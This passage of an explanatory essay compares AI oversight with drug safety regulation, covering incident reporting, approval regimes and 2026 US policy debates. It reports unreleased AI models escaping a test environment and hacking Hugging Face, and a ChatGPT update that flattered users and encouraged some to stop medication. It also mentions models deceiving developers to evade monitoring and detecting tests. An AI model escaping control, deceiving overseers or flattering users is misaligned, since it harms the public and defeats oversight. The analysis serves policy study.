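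METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. Future agreements could also set a date for releasing redacted evidence. Information that would help a competitor today may be of little use to one in two years, but outside researchers could still use it to check the original conclusions.

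## Surveillance after release: drug side effects and AI incidents

An AI developer cannot disclose a harm that never appeared in its tests, even if it publishes every result. Drug companies have the same problem, because some side effects are too rare to appear in a trial and others affect only people who were excluded from it. Regulators and companies therefore keep collecting evidence about a drug's harms after it goes on sale, a practice called **pharmacovigilance**.

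### The rule of three

Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a share p of the people who take it. If n patients take it in a trial, the chance that none of them has liver failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean trial leaves open, statisticians usually look for the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is about e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3 and

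p ≈ 3/n

By the **rule of three**, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a drug with 10 million users would cause 10,000 cases. If only 1,500 of the patients took the drug and the rest took a placebo, the rate could be as high as one in 500.

The rule applies to harms that hardly ever occur without the drug. Other harms are much harder to rule out. If a drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 1% to 1.1%, it also harms one patient in 1,000, but by Lehr's rule a trial would need about 166,000 patients in each group to detect it.

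To show that a model gives a certain dangerous answer in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer needs three million tests without a failure. This is feasible because running a prompt costs much less than testing a patient. But the test conversations have to resemble real ones, and the estimate doesn't hold for users who search for a weakness. Even at a rate of one in a million, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would give 100 dangerous answers a day.

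### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It seemed so safe that people in West Germany could buy it without a prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness. Some of them had babies whose hands or feet grew almost directly from the body.

This defect was so rare that a doctor who saw several cases in a few months had good reason to look for a common cause. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned Grünenthal that its drug was the likely cause, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. In December *The Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician. He had seen severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and he asked whether other doctors had too.

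By then the drug had harmed about 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy. Most doctors had seen one case or none, and nobody was collecting their observations. Governments responded with stricter approval rules, such as the American drug law of 1962, and with reporting schemes. In 1964 Britain introduced the Yellow Card, which doctors could use to report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug had caused it. In 1968 the World Health Organization began pooling reports from ten countries.

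### Finding a signal in the reports

A reporting scheme soon holds far too many reports for anyone to spot a pattern by reading them. Analysts therefore check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

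The **proportional reporting ratio** divides one share by the other:

(30 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6

Drug X clearly meets a common convention for investigating a drug, which requires that the ratio be at least 2, that there be at least three reports, and that chance be an unlikely explanation.

The ratio doesn't tell them how often the drug causes liver failure. If 100,000 people took it and doctors reported one case in ten, the 30 reports represent 300 cases, or three per 1,000 users. If 10 million took it and doctors reported half the cases, the same 30 reports represent 60 cases, or six per million. The first rate is 500 times the second. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the typical study, about 94% of side effects went unreported.

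Reports about other side effects can also hide a signal. If drug X caused a harmless rash that led to 4,000 more reports, liver failure would make up only 0.6% of the drug's reports, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2. News coverage can raise the ratio by prompting doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

### A slow discovery and a fast one

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was a painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. It also caused heart attacks. But many of its users were elderly people with arthritis, who often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one would rarely have suspected the painkiller.

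An early warning came from a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which let it go on selling the drug. That explanation had some basis, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes platelets less likely to clump.

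The answer came from a trial that did have a placebo group, which tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 patients on the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, more than five years after its launch. By then, some 80 million people had taken it.

Health officials found a side effect of the COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna much faster. Americans began receiving the vaccines in December 2020, and by late June 2021 the FDA had added a warning about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Pfizer's main trial had vaccinated about 22,000 people, but few were teenage boys, who had the highest risk. By August 2021 the American reporting system had recorded about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys of 16 and 17. A trial would have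 needed to vaccinate about 28,000 such boys to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, by the rule of three.

The speed had several causes. Myocarditis is unusual in healthy teenagers, and most cases began within days of the second dose. Officials also knew how many doses each age group had received and how many cases to expect without a vaccine, so they could estimate a rate. Their estimate was probably too low, because doctors do not report every case.

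### The case for reporting AI incidents

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a similar system for AI. They argue that a regulator could learn of harms it had not thought to look for, and that a company could fix a fault before it led to a costly accident. Reporting is also fairly cheap for companies, which pay only when something goes wrong. The regulator's costs can be larger, since somebody has to investigate the reports.

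Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones. A narrow list is sensible administratively, but it conflicts with the aim of finding unexpected harms. A scheme set up in 1957 to collect only reports of liver damage and rashes would have missed the birth defects thalidomide caused. Bommasani and colleagues recognise this difficulty and want regulators to revise the list regularly.

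They also suggest that a developer that does enough testing before release, and publishes a summary, could be exempt from compulsory reporting. This is harder to defend because, by the rule of three, no feasible amount of testing makes later reports unnecessary.

### What the law requires

California adopted part of this advice in September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

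- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it)

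The European Union's AI Act has two separate duties, and its definition of a serious incident is much broader:

| Law | Who has to report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The four kinds above | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code specifies two to 15 days |
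| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring | The same | Two to 15 days |

If a chatbot's advice led to one user's death, the incident could count under the European definition but would usually not count in California.

The second row already applies. The third is less certain because the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), standalone systems now have until 2 December 2027, so the duty to report incidents probably has little to apply to before then.

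SB 53, California's AI safety law, did badly in its first big test. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), no law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, but it did. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, even a complete loss of control must be reported only if somebody dies or is hurt.

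Aviation safety officials try to learn from near misses as well as crashes. The hack was the AI equivalent of a serious near miss, and a good reporting system would have captured it. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Those changes would cover another incident of the same kind, but not a model that escaped and did something else.

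*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published in November, describes broader proposals, including more incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, but they are not yet law. Two days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over the hack, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026). The suit may make companies more careful but also less willing to disclose incidents they could keep quiet. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by offering limited immunity to people who report safety problems. Such immunity would be harder to justify for a company whose models had broken into someone else's computers.

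Outsiders will learn little from the reports that California does receive, because they are exempt from the state's public records law, as the text on Counsel Stack shows. The Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an anonymised summary each year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027. By contrast, anyone can download the American vaccine reports and calculate a reporting ratio.

### Reports from users

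Existing databases of AI incidents rely heavily on the news. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites one count that rose from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell consider these figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The trend is also hard to interpret. The count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but if the use of AI doubled in that time, incidents fell relative to use. More attention from journalists could also have raised the count.

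In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting reports from the people who use a particular AI system or are affected by it. Whoever runs the scheme would combine the reports to look for patterns and decide in advance which patterns call for action. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' complaints about an AI note-taker and discover that it makes mistakes with drugs that patients take on a schedule, a pattern that no single complaint would show.

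A regulator with reports about several chatbots could also use the proportional reporting ratio. If 12% of complaints about one chatbot were that it had encouraged someone to stop taking medicine, compared with 2% of complaints about the others, the ratio would be 6. As with drugs, a high ratio would be a reason to investigate, not a measure of how often the problem occurs.

Williams and Scurrell want outside experts to monitor models continuously after release. They argue that some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months and can't appear in a test of single answers. They call drug surveillance the closest analogue. The argument is sound, but nobody has yet tried the design they propose. Monitoring of AI tools is patchy even in medicine. They cite a finding that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

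### The flattering ChatGPT update

Informal reports can lead a company to withdraw an AI update, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the results of its automated tests before release looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. It released the update on 24 and 25 April.

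Some users soon complained that the new version was annoying or worse at quantitative tasks, as Dai and colleagues describe. Others posted conversations in which it supported conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

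The A/B test was in effect a randomised trial and the testers' unease was closer to a case report, but the testers were right. The trial's result was misleading because its endpoint was users' approval, a surrogate that flattery improves. A larger trial with the same endpoint would have been just as misleading. The flattery was common, so the rule of three doesn't explain why the trial missed it. OpenAI had not measured it.

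OpenAI reversed the update in less than a week, whereas Merck took five years to withdraw rofecoxib. But the update's fault was conspicuous, more like thalidomide's than rofecoxib's. Dai and colleagues point out that it affected all sorts of users and produced funny or shocking screenshots, so news of it spread on social media. A model that made lonely users slightly lonelier over a year would produce no such screenshots, and each user could attribute the change to something else.

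The speed also depended on OpenAI running the model on its own computers, where it could replace the update for everyone. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Complete logs that few people can use

A company that runs a chatbot can record every conversation, so it can know how many there were. Most drug reports lack the equivalent figure, the number of people who took the drug. In principle, the company can also count harmful conversations without waiting for anyone to complain. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations by content, which can reveal uses that nobody had thought to look for.

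AI companies' chat logs usually end before any harm occurs. They may show that a chatbot told someone to stop taking his tablets, but not whether he stopped or what happened next. Vaccine researchers can link a dose to a hospital record, but AI companies mostly have no similar link for conversations.

Searching the logs also affects privacy. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries affects it directly, while monitoring a training run does not. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would object to a regulator reading this. But if only the developer may look, the public has to rely on a company with a commercial interest in what it finds. Merck, for example, had the trial data on rofecoxib and chose the interpretation that suited it.

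The hardest problem may be deciding what to count. For myocarditis, doctors had a definition based on symptoms, blood tests and scans. American researchers applied it to 1,991 reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination and accepted 1,626. No comparable definition exists for unhealthy dependence on a chatbot or for harmful flattery, so two companies could search similar logs and publish very different rates. Most conversations flagged by an automated search may also be false alarms, as with any screening test for a rare condition.

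A regulator could start with a few harms that are easier to define, such as a chatbot telling a user to stop a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. Each developer would search a random sample of its conversations and publish the number of cases per million conversations. An outside auditor would check a small part of the sample, with names removed, including conversations the developer had counted as harmless.

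## Drug approval as a model for releasing AI models

A company may not sell a new drug until it has tested the drug and the regulator has accepted the results. Regulators can therefore act before a drug goes on sale, as well as after receiving reports that it has hurt someone. In 2026, American officials, companies and think tanks argued about whether developers of the most capable AI models should need similar permission to release them.

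### How drug companies came to need approval

Under the first American drug law, passed in 1906, a company could sell a medicine without showing the government any evidence. Removing a worthless medicine was hard, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), because officials had to prove that its label was false and, for claims about cures, that the seller meant to deceive. In one case, a former shirt salesman sold an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes remedy. The government showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for the salesman.

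A bill to tighten the law stalled in Congress from 1933 until 107 people, many of them children, died from a medicine that contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Under the 1938 law, companies had to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA did not act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically.

In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove efficacy, meaning that a drug does what they claim it does. The evidence had to come from well-controlled studies, and the FDA had to approve each drug explicitly. According to the FDA's *Part III*, the agency also had to assess the efficacy of every drug introduced since 1938. Alarm about thalidomide helped the law pass, but an efficacy test would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The efficacy requirement came from earlier Senate hearings on drug prices and the poor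 evidence behind many products. But it also protects patients, because a regulator can't judge whether a side effect is acceptable without knowing how much the drug helps.

### What each trial phase is for

Before testing a drug in people, a company sends the FDA its animal results and its plans for the trials. The agency has 30 days to review them and can stop the trials from starting. The FDA's *Step 3* describes what follows:

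| Phase | Participants | Length | Purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, usually healthy | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and look for signs that the drug works | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether patients benefit, and find less common side effects | About 25–30% |
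| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Monitor safety | |

Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each phase (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30) suggests that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

Drug trials start with a few volunteers, which limits the damage from a bad drug. One that is toxic at an ordinary dose will probably harm a few people in phase 1 and never reach thousands of patients. AI developers can also release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected customers and then to everyone. The last step is much more abrupt than in medicine, because a new model can reach millions of people on the first day of its public release.

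### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can approve a drug that does more harm than good, or it can refuse or delay one that would have done more good than harm. If it demands more evidence, it will make the first mistake less often and the second more often.

Critics of the FDA think that it worries too much about approving bad drugs. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives beta blockers as an example. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites unnamed experts who estimated that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. Nobody can check that estimate by counting deaths, because the victims of delay are hard to identify. Critics call them an "invisible graveyard". The family of a child born without arms knew that something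 had gone wrong and could eventually blame thalidomide, but a family that lost someone to a heart attack in 1975 had no reason to suspect a delay in approving a drug. Officials therefore get blamed much more for harmful approvals than for delays.

That bias is real, but the harm from approving a bad drug can also go unnoticed. Encainide and flecainide killed heart patients who were already at risk of sudden death, and their doctors did not notice that the drugs were responsible. Researchers can, however, test a drug already on sale by randomly assigning patients to take it or not. To estimate the harm from a delay, they often have to compare countries, and other differences between those countries can confound the results.

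A made-up example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose that a new drug has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20% chance of costing 3,000. If the regulator approves it now, the expected gain is

0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200 lives a year

If the regulator first waits a year for a trial that correctly shows whether the drug is harmful, it gains nothing that year. But it can then reject a harmful drug, so the expected gain rises to 800 lives a year. Waiting means an expected 200 fewer lives saved in the first year and 600 more in every later year. Approving the drug at once and running the trial anyway would be better still, provided that somebody finishes the trial and the regulator acts on the result.

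### Medicine's quicker routes

The FDA formally adopted that approach in 1992. Under **accelerated approval**, it can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an encouraging effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage. The company must later confirm a real benefit, and this step is the weak point. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of all drugs the FDA approved in 2008, whether or not they received accelerated approval. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%).

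Since 2004 the FDA has also been able to authorise a treatment for emergency use before full approval. Americans first received the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines this way. Both companies had already run large randomised trials, but had followed most participants for only about two months after the second dose.

The FDA has traditionally wanted two large trials before approving a drug. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of significantly beating a placebo in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. A single trial with a stricter threshold can guard against luck just as well, but not against a mistake in how that trial was run. Since 1997 the law has let the agency accept one trial with supporting evidence, and in February 2026 its leaders announced that this would become the default.

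In November 2025 they had also announced a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments of very rare genetic diseases, where there may be too few patients for a randomised trial. They modelled it on the treatment of a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose doctors designed a gene-editing drug for his particular mutation. A company using this route has to identify the cause of the disease and show that the treatment corrects it and that patients do better than expected from the known course of the disease. The FDA published draft guidance in February 2026. Both changes alter how the agency applies existing law, so a later commissioner could reverse them without Congress.

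The mechanism route comes close to meeting Howick's conditions for trusting mechanistic reasoning, because the chain from a single faulty gene to the disease is short and well understood. An AI developer that wanted approval on similar grounds would have to identify the internal features that cause a fault, show that its intervention removes them, and show that the model then behaves better in use. The BLOCK-EM experiments partly met the first two requirements for one implanted fault in small models, but the misalignment came back with longer training.

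Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants drug approval to become faster still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to produce many more drugs, with larger benefits, and worries that they will get stuck in a process that typically takes seven or eight years. He suggests replacing some animal tests and comparison groups with AI analysis and developing more surrogate endpoints. If drugs become much better, shorter trials will be enough to show it. But CAST is a reason to be careful with new surrogates, even if a very good AI proposes them.

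### AI products that the FDA already reviews

The FDA already decides whether companies may sell AI tools for medical use, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Lunde (2026) reviewed all 1,357 AI medical devices that the agency had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and searched for trials of each:

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
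| Posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

Many of these tools are meant to change what doctors do, but for nearly all of them no trial has shown whether patients end up healthier. Some of this gap may be harmless, since software that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that measures deaths. The search could also have missed trials that did not name the device.

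Lunde says one cause is that companies can often get a device cleared by showing that it is similar to one already on the market, which may never have had an outcome trial either. An AI law with a similar rule would let a developer skip most testing by showing that its new model resembles the last one, even though small changes in training can greatly change its behaviour. Lunde adds that regulators in other countries often rely on FDA clearance, so a weak test in one country can affect others.

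### What approval regulation needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regulator's power to make a company test its product and to decide from the results whether the company may go ahead. The power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. It also gives drug companies a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator after a product is approved, because they earn most from their newest products and will soon need approval again. AI companies would have an even stronger reason, because they release new models every few months.

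But the drug approval system also depends on conditions that regulators can mostly take for granted. Carpenter and Ezell doubted in 2024 that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) met those conditions.

Drug approval relies on the product being identifiable. A drug is the same molecule whoever sells it, so a company that wants to sell a generic copy only has to show that the same amount of the active ingredient reaches the blood over the same time. There is no such test for AI models. A customer can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can create risks that were absent when the regulator reviewed it. Requiring approval for every change would stop developers from fixing faults quickly, but exempting small changes would probably let through something like the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

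A regulator would also have to decide when its authority begins. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf is rarely dangerous, but someone can steal a model's weights before its release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should also need approval for large training runs. That question became more pressing in July 2026, when unreleased models escaped from OpenAI's test environment.

**Measurable risks.** Drug regulators know where to look for most harms. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it occurs. With AI, experts may be able to name a possible disaster but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be dangers nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to provoke harmful behaviour in a model with the stress tests American regulators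 ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Cybersecurity may be an exception. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to, so evaluators can set a threshold on something they can observe. This holds for successes, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. Misalignment is much harder to test for, since researchers disagree about what to count and models can often tell when they are being tested.

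**Observable testing.** The FDA knows about a drug trial before it starts, whereas an AI company can run any number of tests on its own computers without telling anyone. Regulators could in principle station people inside AI companies, as they do with banks. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has a budget of $15 million (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). This condition has become easier to meet since 2024 because some companies have let outside evaluators work inside them, but they could withdraw that access.

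**Enforceability.** Insurers generally won't pay for unapproved drugs, and most doctors won't prescribe them, which helps the FDA enforce its rules. An AI regulator would have less help. It could watch the large data centres needed for frontier training, which only a few companies can currently afford. But training methods are becoming more efficient, and developers abroad could ignore American rules. A dangerous drug sold only in another country mostly harms people there, whereas someone can use a dangerous model against targets anywhere.

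Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks as the greatest obstacles, but not as permanent ones. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. European regulators once demanded less evidence but eventually moved towards the American standard, although one might have expected countries to compete by lowering their standards. Regulators could likewise start with lighter rules for AI, such as compulsory reporting, and learn from them what a stricter system needs. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that under this gradual approach, the worst harm might occur before regulators have learned enough.

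### "Just like an FDA drug"

The American debate turned to a specific proposal in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might issue an order under which such models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House chief of staff soon played this down. On 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an order hours before it was due because he feared the order would weaken America's lead over China, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

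Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing. Just Security describes that clause as new, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the May draft had one too. The clearer change was to the review period, which went from 90 days to at most 30.

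The reaction split roughly into two camps. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which came out before the order, made the main arguments against compulsory approval. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model is often obsolete after 10 to 15 months, so a slow review could outlast the product. Delay would also hold back everything people use models for, including drug discovery. Start-ups and university laboratories can't afford lawyers and postponed launches the way large companies can. And because language models produce speech, requiring permission before release might violate the First Amendment.

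Supporters of compulsory review replied that a voluntary scheme cannot bind developers that refuse to take part, the ones the public should worry about most. Just Security argued that the order had already created the hardest part of a workable system, a government benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities, and lacked only the power to enforce it. Sexton noted that the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public.

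For a model with a useful life of 10 to 15 months, a 30-day review takes up 7–10% of that life and a 90-day review takes up 20–30%. Thirty days seems a modest delay for checking a product that could help someone attack a hospital. Ninety days is a serious delay, and a review as long as a drug's would amount to a ban.

### Amodei's June proposal

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on 10 June Amodei called for binding rules. He named cars, aeroplanes and drugs as comparable products, but his main model was the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models for testing by a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research where it could make the other three worse. The government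 could block a model or reverse its release if it found an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

The proposal is closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one, because developers would have to show that a model is acceptably safe but not that it is useful. Customers can usually judge whether a coding assistant works, whereas patients often can't tell whether a drug worked.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. These limits largely address the worry about start-ups and universities, but courts would still have to settle the free speech objection. Anthropic would also find the rules easier to follow than a new competitor that had just crossed the threshold, because it is a large company whose staff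 already do much of this work.

### The Fable shutdown

Two days later, on 12 June, the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without any approval law. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. The government used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so it shut the model down for everyone. Some weeks later, after private talks, the government lifted the restriction. Sexton says the government explained neither its decision nor what had changed to make the model safe.

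The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than an FDA. Cato dislikes the FDA's approach and considers it unsuitable for AI, but the FDA must decide on technical grounds, under powers that Congress defined. A company can find out what standard it must meet, read the reasons for a refusal and appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections, and Cato fears that presidents could use such vague powers to punish companies they dislike.

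Cato is right about the missing safeguards, but its conclusion that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests doesn't follow from this case. By Cato's own account, Anthropic had worked with officials to test the model, and Anthropic said those officials had assured it that the model was safe. The episode suggests that passing the tests gave a developer no protection. The government also used a power that existed before the June order, so it could have done the same even if there had been no review.

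Sexton, writing in August for the think tank Third Way, argued from the same episode that vetting should be compulsory. He compared Fable with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities but faced no such restriction. He thinks the government already has a veto over AI releases, and that a law would make its use predictable. He would either let CAISI decide or have the government license private auditors, and in both cases he wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. A government agency may be slow and open to political pressure, while auditors whom the developers pay may approve too many models.

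In July two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that relies on private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should reach the public. The Secretary's power would therefore be closer to the FDA's power to withdraw a drug than to its power to approve one.

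Cato and Sexton disagree about how much review there should be, but both want Congress to replace improvised decisions with written rules.

### From a voluntary accord to a draft law

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement with Trump. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight boards, but Trump described it only as "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

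Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
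2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test every frontier model, and the government could block it.
3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

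In June Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment. He now wanted it to be able to block internal training and use as well. This is closer to drug law, since the FDA can stop a company from giving a new drug to its first volunteer. The fifth element has no counterpart in drug law, because the FDA slows individual drugs to test them but does not try to control how fast pharmacology advances.

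Anthropic has adopted a small version of the waiting period. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei argues that voluntary steps are not enough, because a single careless company could still endanger the public. To address the worry about China, he proposes combining regulation at home with tighter controls on chip exports and better protection of model weights.

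Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that some Republicans might now support safety rules. A bill will also have to specify what a developer must prove. In 1962 Congress could demand well-controlled studies because medical researchers had been running them since the 1940s. The National Security Agency's benchmark might eventually provide a comparable standard for cyber capabilities, but evaluators have not yet agreed on a standard for loss of control.

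## Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Medicine has no standard for loss of control that AI evaluators could borrow, because a drug has no aims and can't leave the laboratory by itself. This is one of several differences that make alignment harder than medicine. Other differences make it easier, because AI researchers can do things with a model that no doctor can do with a patient.

### Reading, copying and repeating

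AI researchers can examine a model and undo changes to it more easily than doctors can with a patient. They can compare every weight before and after training, change some of them, and restore the old values if the result is worse. A doctor may need a needle biopsy to find out what a drug has done to a patient's liver, and a surgeon who removes the wrong part of a brain can't put it back.

Reading a model's weights is easier than understanding them. Biologists had read nearly the whole human genome by 2003, but drug companies still need trials to find out whether a drug works. For now, being able to undo a change to a model is probably more useful than being able to read its weights, because researchers can switch off part of the model, watch what happens and switch it on again without a theory of how it works.

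Researchers can also compare treated and untreated copies of the same model, and their experiments are much faster than a doctor's. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report using AI agents to look for training methods that make small models safer. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and five agents working in parallel tried roughly 150 methods for a given kind of failure in at most 48 hours. A hospital that tested 150 treatments one after another, following patients for six months each time, would need 75 years.

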